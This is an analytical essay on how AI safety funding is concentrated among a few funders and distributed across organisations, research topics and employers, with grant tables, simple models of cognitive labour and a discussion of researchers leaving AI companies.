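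The first argument is well supported for the largest grantees, given how little the other funders gave in 2025. It is weaker for a group that needs $300,000, which a dozen funders could provide. The second and fifth depend on how independent the new funder would be. If it hired people with the same training and opinions, or copied Coefficient's decisions as donors in an information cascade do, it would repeat Coefficient's mistakes. The third holds for scandals, but not for a crash in AI shares if both funders own them. The fourth is a better argument for several funders of different sizes than for two identical large ones, and Coefficient has already handed its grants for career changes to BlueDot.

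Advocates add that Coefficient Giving could not spend the new money quickly enough, because they doubt that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year. Coefficient's AI giving did more than double, from $351 million in 2025 to over $1 billion in 2026. But two more years of growth at that rate would bring its annual AI grants to about $8 billion, and Coefficient already calls staff time the main limit on its growth.

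### The costs of a second funder

Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new funder may hire them from an existing one. Michael Belinsky, who led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. On 1 November, Schmidt's website still listed no successor, and the organisation had announced no awards from its three calls for AI safety proposals that year, though the delay may have other causes. Coefficient had to close one of its calls so that its staff could look for people to start new organisations, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Finding founders takes much more staff time per dollar than judging applications. Advocates of new funders reply that about 260,000 aid workers recently lost their jobs and that some could become good grantmakers, although few of them can have experience judging AI research.

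Manifund's estimates don't clearly show that larger funders need fewer staff per dollar, although economies of scale should have that effect. Coefficient expects to give $13 million per AI safety staff member in 2026, Longview $11 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $6 million. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give $40 million with a single employee. Grant size and depth of investigation probably explain more of the difference than the size of the funder.

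Two funders may both pay for the same project in full, or each may wait for the other. Lightcone Commons points out that early investors in a company get more shares for their money, while a donor who waits may find that others have already paid. To solve this, the platform divides the cost in proportion to what each donor gives in the round. If one donor gives $30 million in total, another gives $10 million, and both want to fund a $400,000 project, they pay $300,000 and $100,000. The platform and its evaluators charge 5% on top, or $20,000 here, which is much less than the cost of paying for the project twice.

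The most serious objection to having several funders is the unilateralist's curse. If any one of them can launch a project alone, the most optimistic funder decides whether it happens. A harmful project, such as research that makes dangerous AI easier to build, can go ahead if just one funder misjudges it.

Suppose each funder independently rejects 30% of good projects by mistake and accepts 10% of harmful ones.

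| Funders | Good project finds no backer | Harmful project finds a backer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 9% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 41% |
| 15 | Almost never | 79% |

Adding a second funder gets 21 more of every hundred good projects funded, but also 9 more of every hundred harmful ones. After five funders, almost all the good projects are already funded, but each additional funder still funds more harmful ones. If good and harmful projects are equally common and equally important, two funders do best with these numbers, and five do slightly worse than one. If there are ten good projects for every harmful one, the best number is four.

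This supports the advocates' main reply, that they want a handful of large funders, not hundreds. They also point out that a lone funder can make a harmful grant with no peer to dissuade it. Their other reply is that funders can share information and defer to the majority, much as the philosophers who described the curse recommended. If five funders in the example backed only projects that at least three of them approved, they would fund 1% of harmful projects. But they would also reject 16% of good projects, and a group with an unusual idea would again face something like a single funder.

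In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. The fund's chief executive later acknowledged that that year's process had caused confusion and delays, and that some projects its evaluators had recommended went unfunded as a result.

A few more large funders would be better on balance, provided that they judge projects independently and talk to one another about dangerous ones. This conclusion depends on how often projects are harmful, which nobody has measured. For work that could at worst be useless, the unilateralist's curse wastes only money.

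### Coefficient's own position

Coefficient Giving agrees that it provides a "concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and wants others to correct its blind spots. It admits that it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had supported some of that research in the meantime.

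It also says that Good Ventures is the wrong funder for some groups. A conservative policy group is more persuasive with conservative donors, and a group that works on European law benefits from European donors. Good Ventures has declined to fund some right-of-centre policy work that Coefficient's staff would support. Coefficient recommends such groups to other donors, but those donors often refuse.

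Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want less than half of their income to come from any one source. This creates an implicit match for other donations. If a group accepts at most a fraction c of its income from Good Ventures, each dollar from elsewhere allows it to accept another c / (1 − c) dollars from Good Ventures.

| Maximum share from Good Ventures | Good Ventures money unlocked by $1 from others |
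|---|---|
| 40% | $0.67 |
| 50% | $1.00 |
| 80% | $4.00 |

Coefficient estimates the typical match at about one dollar per outside dollar and has occasionally offered formal matches at the same rate. If a group at its self-imposed 50% limit loses $1 million from an outside donor, it must also give up $1 million from Good Ventures to stay within that limit. The limit protects the group from depending on Good Ventures, but it makes smaller donors more important than the size of their gifts suggests.

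For these reasons, Coefficient said in October 2025 that it could typically offer outside donors grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures gave to AI safety. If that is right, funding was divided inefficiently, because in an efficient division the last dollar achieves the same everywhere. Coefficient was recruiting donors when it published the estimate, which also predates the expansion of 2026. Still, it is an unusual estimate for a dominant funder to publish, since it implies that the field would gain from money that Good Ventures doesn't control.

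Coefficient advises more than 20 donors who give to AI safety and helps them choose their own grants rather than pooling their money, which could make the field less dependent on it. But it has also made far larger grants in 2026 than before, and few other funders could match them when they come up for renewal.

### Whether grantees change their work to suit the funder

A group that depends on one funder may choose projects it expects the funder to like. Staff at some nonprofits ask in strategy meetings what Coefficient would think of a plan. Braun (2026) wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that job and funding incentives discourage AI safety researchers from taking on ambitious problems. This evidence is anecdotal. Someone replying to Braun also argued that ambition had made one branch of research worse, so if funding does discourage ambition, that might sometimes improve the research.

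There is firmer evidence that Coefficient Giving influences the size of its grantees' plans. It says it has encouraged groups to propose larger budgets, and names Redwood Research and Epoch AI as two that are now expanding. It also decides which new organisations ought to exist and looks for people to found them. Through Project Tailwind, which began in September 2026, it offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million. It also publishes a list of ideas it wants to fund, and founders who choose from that list are openly adapting their plans to the funder.

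None of this shows that researchers give up work they think is more valuable. Coefficient could be choosing groups that already agree with it, and its staff say they have funded hundreds of people who reject major premises of its work on catastrophic risks. The groups want to limit Good Ventures' share of their income, which suggests they see some danger in depending on it, but in policy work the danger may be to their reputation rather than their choice of topics.

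Good Ventures' withdrawal from several kinds of work would be a better test. Researchers could classify each group's publications and grant proposals by topic for two years before and after the withdrawal, then compare groups that relied heavily on Good Ventures with similar groups that did not. If the dependent groups moved towards the topics it still funded and the others did not, money would be the likely reason. The comparison would have to include groups that closed, because a field's topics can also change when people who refuse to adapt run out of money.

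## How AI safety money is divided among organisations

To find out whether Coefficient Giving comes closer to dividing its money evenly among hundreds of groups or giving most of it to a few, an analyst has to add up what each organisation receives from every funder, but the records are weakest for the largest grants.

### Trace, a database of AI safety grants

Manifund built the most comprehensive funding record, a public database called Trace, because it often needed to know how much particular groups had raised and when. According to *Announcing Trace*, in August 2026 the database covered $2.8 billion across more than 4,500 grants to more than 1,800 recipients. The average was roughly $620,000 per grant and $1.6 million per recipient.

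Averages don't show how concentrated funding is, and the announcement gives no totals for individual recipients. Anyone can download the grants and add them up by recipient, but a Gini coefficient calculated from those totals would be unreliable. Manifund enters its best guesses for funders that don't report their donations. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Trace lists an estimated $47 million in total giving but itemises only 9% of it. A ranking of recipients would either omit the other $43 million or show it as a single very large recipient.

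Trace also includes many grants for other causes, such as animal welfare, because it copies the full grant lists of Coefficient and EA Funds. An analyst could filter these out by label, but AI software assigned most of the labels, and Manifund warns that some may be wrong. Such errors matter most for large grants, since one mislabelled $20 million grant could change the top ten.

Missing grants are probably a bigger problem. Coefficient's public database is one of Trace's main sources, and Manifund found that it omits the grants to Resolution and Redwood Research and the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute. By November, Coefficient's two funds that cover AI showed $287 million for 2026, although Coefficient had committed $352 million to AI safety in August alone. Trace also collects recipients' announcements, which may fill some gaps. Where they don't, funding looks more evenly divided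 than it is, because the missing grants include the largest ones.

### From $100 to $160 million

Separate announcements and published rounds give a clearer picture of the range of grants.

| Funder and period | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, up to November 2026 | 1,276 | $9.15 million | $7,200 |
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 33 | $1 million | $30,300 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2025 | 20 | $1.2 million | $60,000 |
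| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | 88 | $34.3 million | $390,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 main round | 115 | $63.1 million | $549,000 |
| Coefficient Giving's main AI fund, 2025 | 189 | $324 million | $1.7 million |
| Coefficient to Epoch AI, 2026 | 1 | $68 million | $68 million |
| Coefficient to Redwood Research, 2026 | 1 | Over $70 million | Over $70 million |
| Coefficient to Resolution, 2026 | 1 | $160 million | $160 million |

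The grant to Resolution is 17 times as large as all of BlueDot's 1,276 grants combined. Most of BlueDot's grants are rapid grants, which are far smaller than its average grant. The other 95, presumably for people changing careers, average about $59,000.

Very large grants are a recent development. Of 24 grants that Open Philanthropy listed from around the start of 2025, half were below $600,000, and the largest was $5.4 million, to the University of Oxford. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026.

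Resolution is a research nonprofit that combines mathematical theory with experiments, hoping to find principled reasons to trust an AI system before anyone builds it. It initially sought $100–150 million. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on its hiring and computing needs. Coefficient is its only funder so far and confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, so the base alone is $1.35–2.7 million per person, which has to cover computing as well as salaries.

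Redwood receives about $35 million a year for two years, and Epoch about $23 million a year for three. Epoch's renewal is more than double what Coefficient gave it in the previous four years combined, so its yearly support has grown more than 2.6-fold.

These figures put an upper limit on how concentrated the recipients can be. Manifund expects the funders in its table to give $1,852 million in 2026. If no organisation gets more than $160 million, the largest share is at most 8.6%. The HHI cannot exceed 100 times the largest percentage share, because each organisation's squared share is at most its own share times the largest one. The HHI for recipients is therefore below about 860, compared with 3,300 for funders. Even if the true total were only $1 billion, the limit would be 1,600.

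AI safety money comes from a few sources but is spread across many organisations. Resolution, Redwood and Epoch together account for about 16% of the expected total. This share is inflated because it compares several years of commitments with a single year's giving and includes $52 million that Resolution may never receive.

### One round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists nearly every grant it recommends, so its rounds allow exact calculations. In 2025 it recommended 88 grants totalling $34.33 million.

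| Measure | 2025 round |
|---|---|
| Largest grant (AI Futures Project, $2.0 million) | 5.9% of the money |
| Ten largest grants | 38% |
| Smaller half of the grants | 15% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.51 |
| HHI | 235 |

The money was about as concentrated as it would be among 43 organisations of equal size. The median grant was about $240,000.

The closest comparison in biomedical science is the NIH's funding of organisations, since it also involves one funder in one year. The top tenth of organisations receive about 70% of NIH money, while the nine largest of the fund's 88 grants, also about a tenth, made up 35% of the total. But several of the fund's grants support one person's work, and its distribution is closer to that among individual NIH investigators, where the top tenth receive 40%.

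The ranking depends on what counts as a recipient. Many small projects have no charity of their own and use a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives money on their behalf. Lightcone Infrastructure runs its own programmes and also received money for four other projects on the list. It ranks first by receiving charity, with $2.5 million or 7.3% of the round, but fifth by project.

The list also shows promises rather than payments. About $9.7 million, or 28% of the total, was in matching pledges, which the fund pays only if the grantee raises money elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose a rate of 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it must raise about $2.8 million to collect its full pledge of $696,000. Groups that other donors already like will find this easier, so the money could end up less equally divided than the list shows.

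### Turnover among the largest recipients

The fund's ten largest grantees received 40% of the money in its 2024 round, almost the same share as in 2025. Only one of them, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, was also among the ten largest in 2025. Four others received smaller grants that year, and the remaining five received none.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations, went from $54,000 to $1.6 million in funding from the fund. Three evaluators accounted for 97% of the larger sum. The fund's evaluators are temporary, so a new group can rank the same applicants differently. Some of the groups that dropped out of the fund's top ten may not have applied, and their total income didn't necessarily fall.

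The largest recipients across the field have also changed. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, which made it the leading recipient then. By 2025 CSET was supporting other groups, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists it among FAR.AI's principal supporters. OpenAI once received a grant from Open Philanthropy, and its foundation is now on course to become the field's second-largest funder.

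Resolution, Redwood and Epoch did not exist in 2019, whereas the three largest British charities stayed the same for 13 years. Three organisations are too few to estimate turnover reliably, but high turnover is plausible in a fast-growing field because a newcomer can reach the top without taking money from other organisations.

There is less turnover among people in AI safety than among organisations. Resolution is new, but its leader, Geoffrey Irving, had already worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and been chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. A ranking by organisation therefore makes the field look more open to outsiders than it is.

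### Timaeus and the value of a first grant

Timaeus is a good case for testing the theories of cumulative advantage and imitation. It uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn. Its first grant came from four of Manifund's regrantors, people who receive a budget and make grants on their own judgement.

| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Manifund regrantors | $143,000 |
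| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $343,000 |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,557,000 |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $276,000 |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | $160 million |

The amounts for 2023 to 2025 went to Timaeus itself. It then merged with Resolution, so the last row is not its own income. The date of Open Philanthropy's two grants comes from Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*.

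Manifund (2026) treated its regrant as if it had bought shares in a start-up. On that basis, the $143,000 stake would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the regranting programme's entire budget to date of $5.2 million. Manifund published the calculation while raising money for the next year of regranting.

The 53-fold return measures the group's later fundraising, not the quality of its research. If funders copied one another, an early grant to a mediocre group would produce the same multiple, so the return cannot show whether the regrantors found an excellent group or helped an ordinary one raise money.

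Other details weakly favour the first explanation. Timaeus said in its launch announcement that its executive director had trained under Evan Hubinger, one of the four regrantors, and that Hubinger also advised the new organisation. He therefore knew the group much better than a stranger reading an application would. The announcement also lists a conference in June and July 2023, before the regrant, so some of the work was already under way. Without Manifund, the founders might have found money elsewhere a few months later.

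Tracing the $160 million back to the first grant is even harder. Of Resolution's seven named founders, four came from Timaeus and three from the AI Security Institute, including Irving, who leads Resolution. Coefficient described its grant as support for a new organisation under Irving. Nobody can tell from these facts whether Resolution would have existed without Timaeus, or how much money it would have received.

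The successes also need to be compared with all the other grants. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million. The fundraising post describes only six successes and doesn't discuss what happened to most of the others. If first grants had no effect on later funding, and one new project in 200 ended up in a very large organisation anyway, Manifund would still have a 63% chance of having backed at least one such project.

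Manifund's regrantors gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, after the group had already received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund finds this success less exciting for that reason. Its $38,000 grant to ChinaTalk, a publication that covers Chinese technology, was the publication's first outside money. The grant let the founder spend less time on paid consulting, and larger funders followed. This suggests that early money can matter even when later funders don't copy the first one, because it gives recipients time to produce work that others can judge.

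EA Funds (2026) argues that large grants to established organisations depend on the small grants that got them started. That is true of Timaeus, but nearly every large organisation was once small, so the same history would appear whether or not a particular early grant was necessary. A fair test would compare organisations that got early grants with similar ones that didn't.

The first round of grantmaking.ai, the public database of projects seeking money, allows a comparison between funded and unfunded projects. Reviewers endorsed 91 of its 581 applications, and the available $1 million paid for 33 projects, so at least 58 endorsed projects went unfunded. In 2028, someone could check how many projects in each group had raised money elsewhere, after making sure that reviewers had rated the two groups similarly. If 10% of the unfunded projects had raised money, around 35% of the funded ones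 would need to have done so for the test to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Grants averaging $30,000 may not have that large an effect, but combining several such rounds could reveal a smaller one.

### Why few organisations receive very large grants

People who give and receive very large grants often say that the field has too few founders. Coefficient describes "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". Resolution's founders also see a shortage of experienced researchers who could help start organisations, and admit that they may worsen it by hiring those researchers themselves. If founders are scarce, additional money will go mostly to existing groups or to the few teams that can start large ones.

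Another explanation is that grantmakers don't have enough time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimated in May 2026 that a new member of Coefficient's AI staff would move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. With about 200 working days in a year, $100 million comes to $500,000 a day, so a $50,000 grant that takes one day to investigate would have to do ten times as much good per dollar as other grants to justify the time. At $30 million a year, it would have to do three times as much. A funder in this position will neglect even excellent small grants, so it makes sense to leave small grants to organisations such as BlueDot.

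One commenter on that post, who had evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that time was the real limit. The commenter thought five established groups could each use another $10 million: Palisade Research, Apollo Research, METR, MATS and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The fund's temporary evaluators distribute millions to such groups after a month or two of work. In 2025 the fund recommended a total of $2.75 million for four of the five.

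Coefficient replied that a good group might still lack money for four reasons. The group might want to rely less on Coefficient, or its next project might fall below Coefficient's bar. Coefficient might have funded it too recently to investigate again, or might not yet have reached it in the queue. The last two reasons result from a shortage of staff time. The first results from having a dominant funder, and hiring more grantmakers at Coefficient would not solve it.

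The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended more money than it planned to, which suggests that good proposals are not scarce. It recommended $34 million in 2025 after planning for $10–20 million, and $63 million in 2026 after planning for $14–28 million. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) listed groups that could use still more money from other donors. An earlier list of this kind deserved some caution, according to *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, because evaluators had put less effort into it than into the main recommendations.

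Small proposals don't seem to be scarce either. Funding another 58 projects at grantmaking.ai's average would have cost about $1.8 million, or 1% of the grant to Resolution. *We're building grantmaking.ai* argued that the lack of grantmaking capacity was worst for small opportunities. Coefficient expects to keep rejecting good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets.

AI safety probably has many good small proposals but few teams that could run a large laboratory. A project that deserves $30,000 may have one researcher and no plan to hire anyone, so the existence of many such projects does not show that many groups could use $50 million well.

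Resolution adds that AI companies may refuse to share their newest models with outside researchers who lack strong security, and that one organisation can spread the fixed cost of that security over many projects. This is a reason to think a large grant is efficient. Resolution also expected to raise money more easily as one large organisation than several small ones would, but this advantage has nothing to do with the quality of the research. It hopes to offset the advantage by passing on some of its money and recommending smaller groups to funders.

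Shortages of grantmakers' time and of founders both help explain why a few grants are so large, and their effects are hard to separate while both persist. The average grant in Coefficient's main AI fund rose from $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in the part of 2026 its database covers, even though the database is missing some large grants. If staff time is the main limit, the average should fall as Coefficient hires more grantmakers and they fund smaller projects. If the main limit is a shortage of founders, new staff will find few new teams to fund, and the average should keep rising with the budget.

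## How researchers and topics are distributed

When most new money goes to existing groups, it also goes to the problems they already study. That may be the best use of the money, but a field can put too many people on its most promising problem, since each extra person adds less than the one before. Philosophers of science have worked out under what conditions researchers would avoid this mistake even if they cared only about their own careers.

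### Credit for coming first

Credit for a scientific discovery goes to whoever makes it first, and someone who finishes a week later gets almost none. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) argued that this rule spreads researchers across projects in a way that benefits society.

He was building on Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), which starts from the problem that if all scientists choose the approach the evidence favours, nobody works on an alternative in case that approach fails. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical arguments seemed to rule out continental drift, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Du Toit's persistence benefited geology even if it was unreasonable.

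In one version of Kitcher's model, n researchers who take the same approach have this chance of solving the problem:

P(n) = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance of success with unlimited staff, and k sets how quickly extra people help. At most one approach can work, everyone can recognise a correct answer, and everyone on the successful approach is equally likely to be first.

Suppose ten researchers choose between approach A (p = 60%) and approach B (p = 30%), with k = 0.5 for both.

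| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that someone succeeds | Chance of the prize, each on A | Chance of the prize, each on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60% | 6.0% | – |
| 9 | 1 | 71% | 6.6% | 11.8% |
| 8 | 2 | 78% | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| 7 | 3 | 81% | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 83% | 9.5% | 6.5% |

If all ten researchers choose A, the approach more likely to work, the field has a 60% chance of success. A researcher who wants the prize has a 6.0% chance of winning it if she stays on A with the other nine, but 11.8% if she works alone on B, so she switches. Two more gain by following her. A fourth would see his chance fall from 8.3% to 6.5%, so he stays on A. Because the researchers each pursue the prize, the field's chance of success rises to 81%, close to the 83% that the best possible split would give.

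When k is large, each approach is close to its full chance of success, and researchers stop switching once p₁/n = p₂/(N − n). The number of researchers on A is then about p₁N/(p₁ + p₂), or 6.7 here.

One person too many stays on A because part of each researcher's chance of winning the prize is taken from colleagues, as in Frank and Cook's contests. A rule that rewarded people for what they add to the chance of success, which Strevens calls Marge, would produce the best split, six and four. But applying it would require working out what each person had added, which is usually much harder than seeing who came first.

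Two of the model's assumptions fit AI safety badly. Researchers may argue for years over whether a training method has made an AI system trustworthy, whereas chemists can check a proposed molecular structure. Donors also pay nonprofits in advance for a plan rather than afterwards for a solution. The prospect of being first is therefore a weaker reason to choose a neglected problem in AI safety than in chemistry.

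Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, argued that rewarding only the first result discourages researchers from repeating one another's work, and that Kitcher's and Strevens's conclusions depend on strong assumptions about whether findings are reliable. In the example, a false "solution" from approach A would end the search while the answer was still unknown.

### Why researchers crowd together

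The ten researchers spread out only because each knows what the other nine are doing. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) tested what happens without that knowledge. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project with equal prizes and equal maximum chances of success. They scattered the scientists over a surface representing how closely they communicated, and each scientist saw only the choices of those within a certain distance.

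The best division put most of the scientists on the harder project, and with full information they divided themselves well. When they could see only about 37% of the surface, most worked on the easier project. Below about 13%, nobody worked on the harder one. Each scientist could still see around sixty colleagues at that point. A field of only sixty would do best to put everyone on the easier project, and each scientist chose as if the field were that small.

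Large fields can also get stuck when an approach needs a critical mass. Kitcher's other formula describes an approach in which the first few people achieve little and M people realise its full potential:

P(n) = p × (3n² − 2n³/M) / M², for n up to M

Suppose 100 researchers choose between the same two approaches, M is 20, and everyone starts on A. Each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. Anyone who moved to B alone would have only a 0.2% chance, so nobody moves. If three people moved together, each would have a slightly better than 0.6% chance, and others would then gain by following until about 33 people were on B. The field's chance of success would rise from 60% to 90%.

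Kitcher therefore saw some benefit in laboratory directors who can take their students with them to a new problem, though a director can just as easily keep students on an old one.

Shared tools add to the crowding. In the example with ten researchers, suppose approach A already has good software and people on B must build their own, which halves B's chance of success however many people work on it. The first person to switch would have a 5.9% chance of the prize instead of 6.0%, so all ten would stay on A. A split of six and four would still raise the field's chance of success from 60% to 70%.

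The main training programmes in AI safety work by apprenticeship, so supervisors strongly influence research topics. In each cohort of MATS, a research fellowship, about 120 fellows work with about 100 mentors from AI companies, government institutes and nonprofits that already have research programmes. Each mentor's stream reviewed its own applicants until the summer 2026 cohort, which was the first with a central review. Central review could make admissions fairer, but it also gives more weight to a single idea of a good candidate.

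Employers also influence topics before they hire anyone. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders about the skills they needed, so that programmes like its own could prepare people better. This preparation helps graduates find jobs, but employers can't ask for skills in a subject that nobody has started to study.

Funders' calls for proposals may have the most direct effect, because they offer money for work on specific topics. They can also overlap with training, since fellows mentored by Coefficient grantmakers may draft part of a future call, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

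### The 68% on evaluations, and the calls that followed

By one count of Open Philanthropy's grant database, 68% of the $28 million in technical AI safety grants for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. Grants for all other technical work had fallen significantly, to about $9 million. The analyst who made the count worried that the field would know exactly when dangerous systems had arrived but not how to make them safe. A commenter added that government institutes were already concentrating on evaluations.

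A member of the funder's technical grantmaking staff agreed with most of the analysis but said that many of these grants came from a dedicated call for proposals. The 68% therefore reflects that call's subject more than the funder's view of the whole field.

The count also covers only a sixth of Coefficient's $168 million in commitments for 2024. If none of the remaining money went to evaluations and benchmarks, they would make up only 11% of the total.

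Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, gave two reasons why it had not funded more. It had too few technical grantmakers, and staff who looked for missed opportunities were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. A themed funding call can help with both problems because it prompts researchers to write proposals and lets a small staff compare similar ones.

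The next call was much broader. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, which closed to most applicants in April 2025, offered about $40 million over five months for 21 research areas. Stars marked eight favourites, including attempts to make AI systems misbehave despite their training and experiments on whether a system will fake good behaviour while its makers are testing it. Three areas faced a higher bar, and applicants with a choice were told to avoid them:

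- AI systems designed from the start to be easier to understand
- Conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI
- Entirely new approaches to aligning AI systems far more capable than people

Open Philanthropy said the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and was not meant to rank the most important research. To reduce crowding in one area, it also used the call to ask for alternatives to sparse autoencoders, then the most widely studied method of finding meaningful patterns inside AI models.

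By 2026 a single grant could exceed the budget of a whole funding call. Coefficient's $160 million for Resolution, which combines theory with experiments, is four times the budget of the 2025 call and more than eight times the total for evaluations and benchmarks in the 2024 count. Redwood Research, which received over $70 million, is best known for work on AI control, which aims to prevent harm from a system that may be working against its users. Each topic's share of the money now depends heavily on how analysts classify a few organisations.

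### Topics by papers and by staff

The three largest machine learning conferences accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, not counting the last conference of 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety research based on their titles and abstracts. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

Interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally, is the largest of 17 topics, with 28% of the safety papers. Training methods account for 20%, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail) for 13%, and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) for 12%. The six largest topics account for 89%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, is about 1,640, roughly what six topics of equal size would produce. Merging adversarial robustness and red-teaming, which are similar, would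 raise it to about 1,950.

The largest topic has changed. Adversarial robustness led from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

According to one list of organisations, those active in technical AI safety in September 2025 had about 620 full-time staff in total.

| Topic | Share of safety papers, 2019–2026 | Share of technical staff, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 28% | 20% |
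| Evaluations | 2% | 16% |
| AI control | 0.4% | 2% |
| Agent foundations (the mathematics of goal-directed systems) | 1% | 1% |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because the papers in the second row cover only tests for dangerous abilities and the staff list gives each organisation a single topic. For example, all 40 of Anthropic's researchers on the list count towards interpretability, although the company also works on other things. Half of the evaluation staff work at the UK's AI Security Institute.

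Still, the gap for evaluations is too large for labels alone to explain. Many evaluators write reports for governments and companies instead of submitting papers to conferences. Work on AI control also often appears first as a report or blog post. Counts of conference papers therefore understate the work on some topics, and the 2024 grants probably overstated the work on evaluations.

### Where researchers work

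AI safety had about 400 full-time staff in 2022, about 300 of them in technical roles. By September 2025 it had about 1,100, with roughly 600 in technical roles and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Grouping the technical staff on the 2025 list by type of employer gives these approximate numbers.

| Employer | Technical staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits, start-ups and training programmes | 350 | 56% |
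| Universities | 130 | 21% |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 90 | 15% |
| Government institutes | 50 | 8% |

The figure for companies is the least certain. In March 2026 Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. OpenAI reportedly had about 200 of them, but the earlier list includes only 15 technical and 10 policy staff there. Hiring can hardly explain an eightfold difference in six months, so the two counts must be based on different definitions of safety work. If all 373 did technical work, the companies' share would be about 42% instead of 15%.

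The list probably undercounts universities as well. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that the list left out many Chinese groups. The list also leaves out people who study safety without working for an organisation known for it. In 2026 only 150 of 954 safety papers had a confirmed link to one of the field's known organisations or funders, compared with five of nine in 2019.

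No count of researchers by city or country is complete, but government staff are clearly distributed unevenly. The UK's AI Security Institute had 75 technical and policy staff in 2025, more than any other organisation on the list. The European AI Office had 50, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had 10.

Training programmes probably keep the geographic distribution of researchers stable. In 2026, MATS offered places in Berkeley, in London or remotely, depending on the mentor's preference. Fellows who spend twelve weeks near a mentor are likely to make most of their professional contacts in that city.

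MATS had trained 446 fellows in four years and reported that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security. Around 10% had helped found start-ups in the field, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. Its 2025 alumni survey had 123 respondents, and MATS warns that engaged and successful people were much more likely to answer. Some jobs are also hard to classify. One early graduate who reported working on AI capabilities described the job as "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic".

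### Should safety researchers leave AI companies?

Some researchers want to change this distribution. Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop deep learning, the basis of today's AI, wrote *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* in October 2026. In it, he asked people he had trained or influenced to leave the companies that build the most advanced AI. He argued that safety teams were not slowing a dangerous race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with their company's aim of releasing its next model.

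Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition leads every company to spend too little on safety. If he is right, adding one more careful person to a safety team does not address the main problem.

Bengio conceded that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. They may also influence decisions that outsiders learn about only later. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that leading researchers were pressing for change from within. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), Jacob Coxon's resignation differed from earlier ones because colleagues still at Anthropic supported him. They could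 support him from inside only because they had not already left.

Bengio also has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that hopes to hire such people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. LawZero had about ten technical staff in 2025, so it may well need researchers more than money.

Under Kitcher's model, the choice between the two depends on how much one person would add in each place, not on which place matters more. If a tenth of the 373 people in Olson's count moved to METR, they would more than double its 2025 technical staff of 31, while the companies would keep the other nine-tenths. People who leave together can also start something none of them could start alone, like the three researchers who switched approaches at once.

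The comparison is incomplete because the people who leave will probably be the most worried, and a company may replace them with people who object less. The case for leaving is therefore stronger for researchers who can do the same work outside the company, such as policy analysis or tests of released models, than for those who need access to unreleased models or have a say in how the company trains them.

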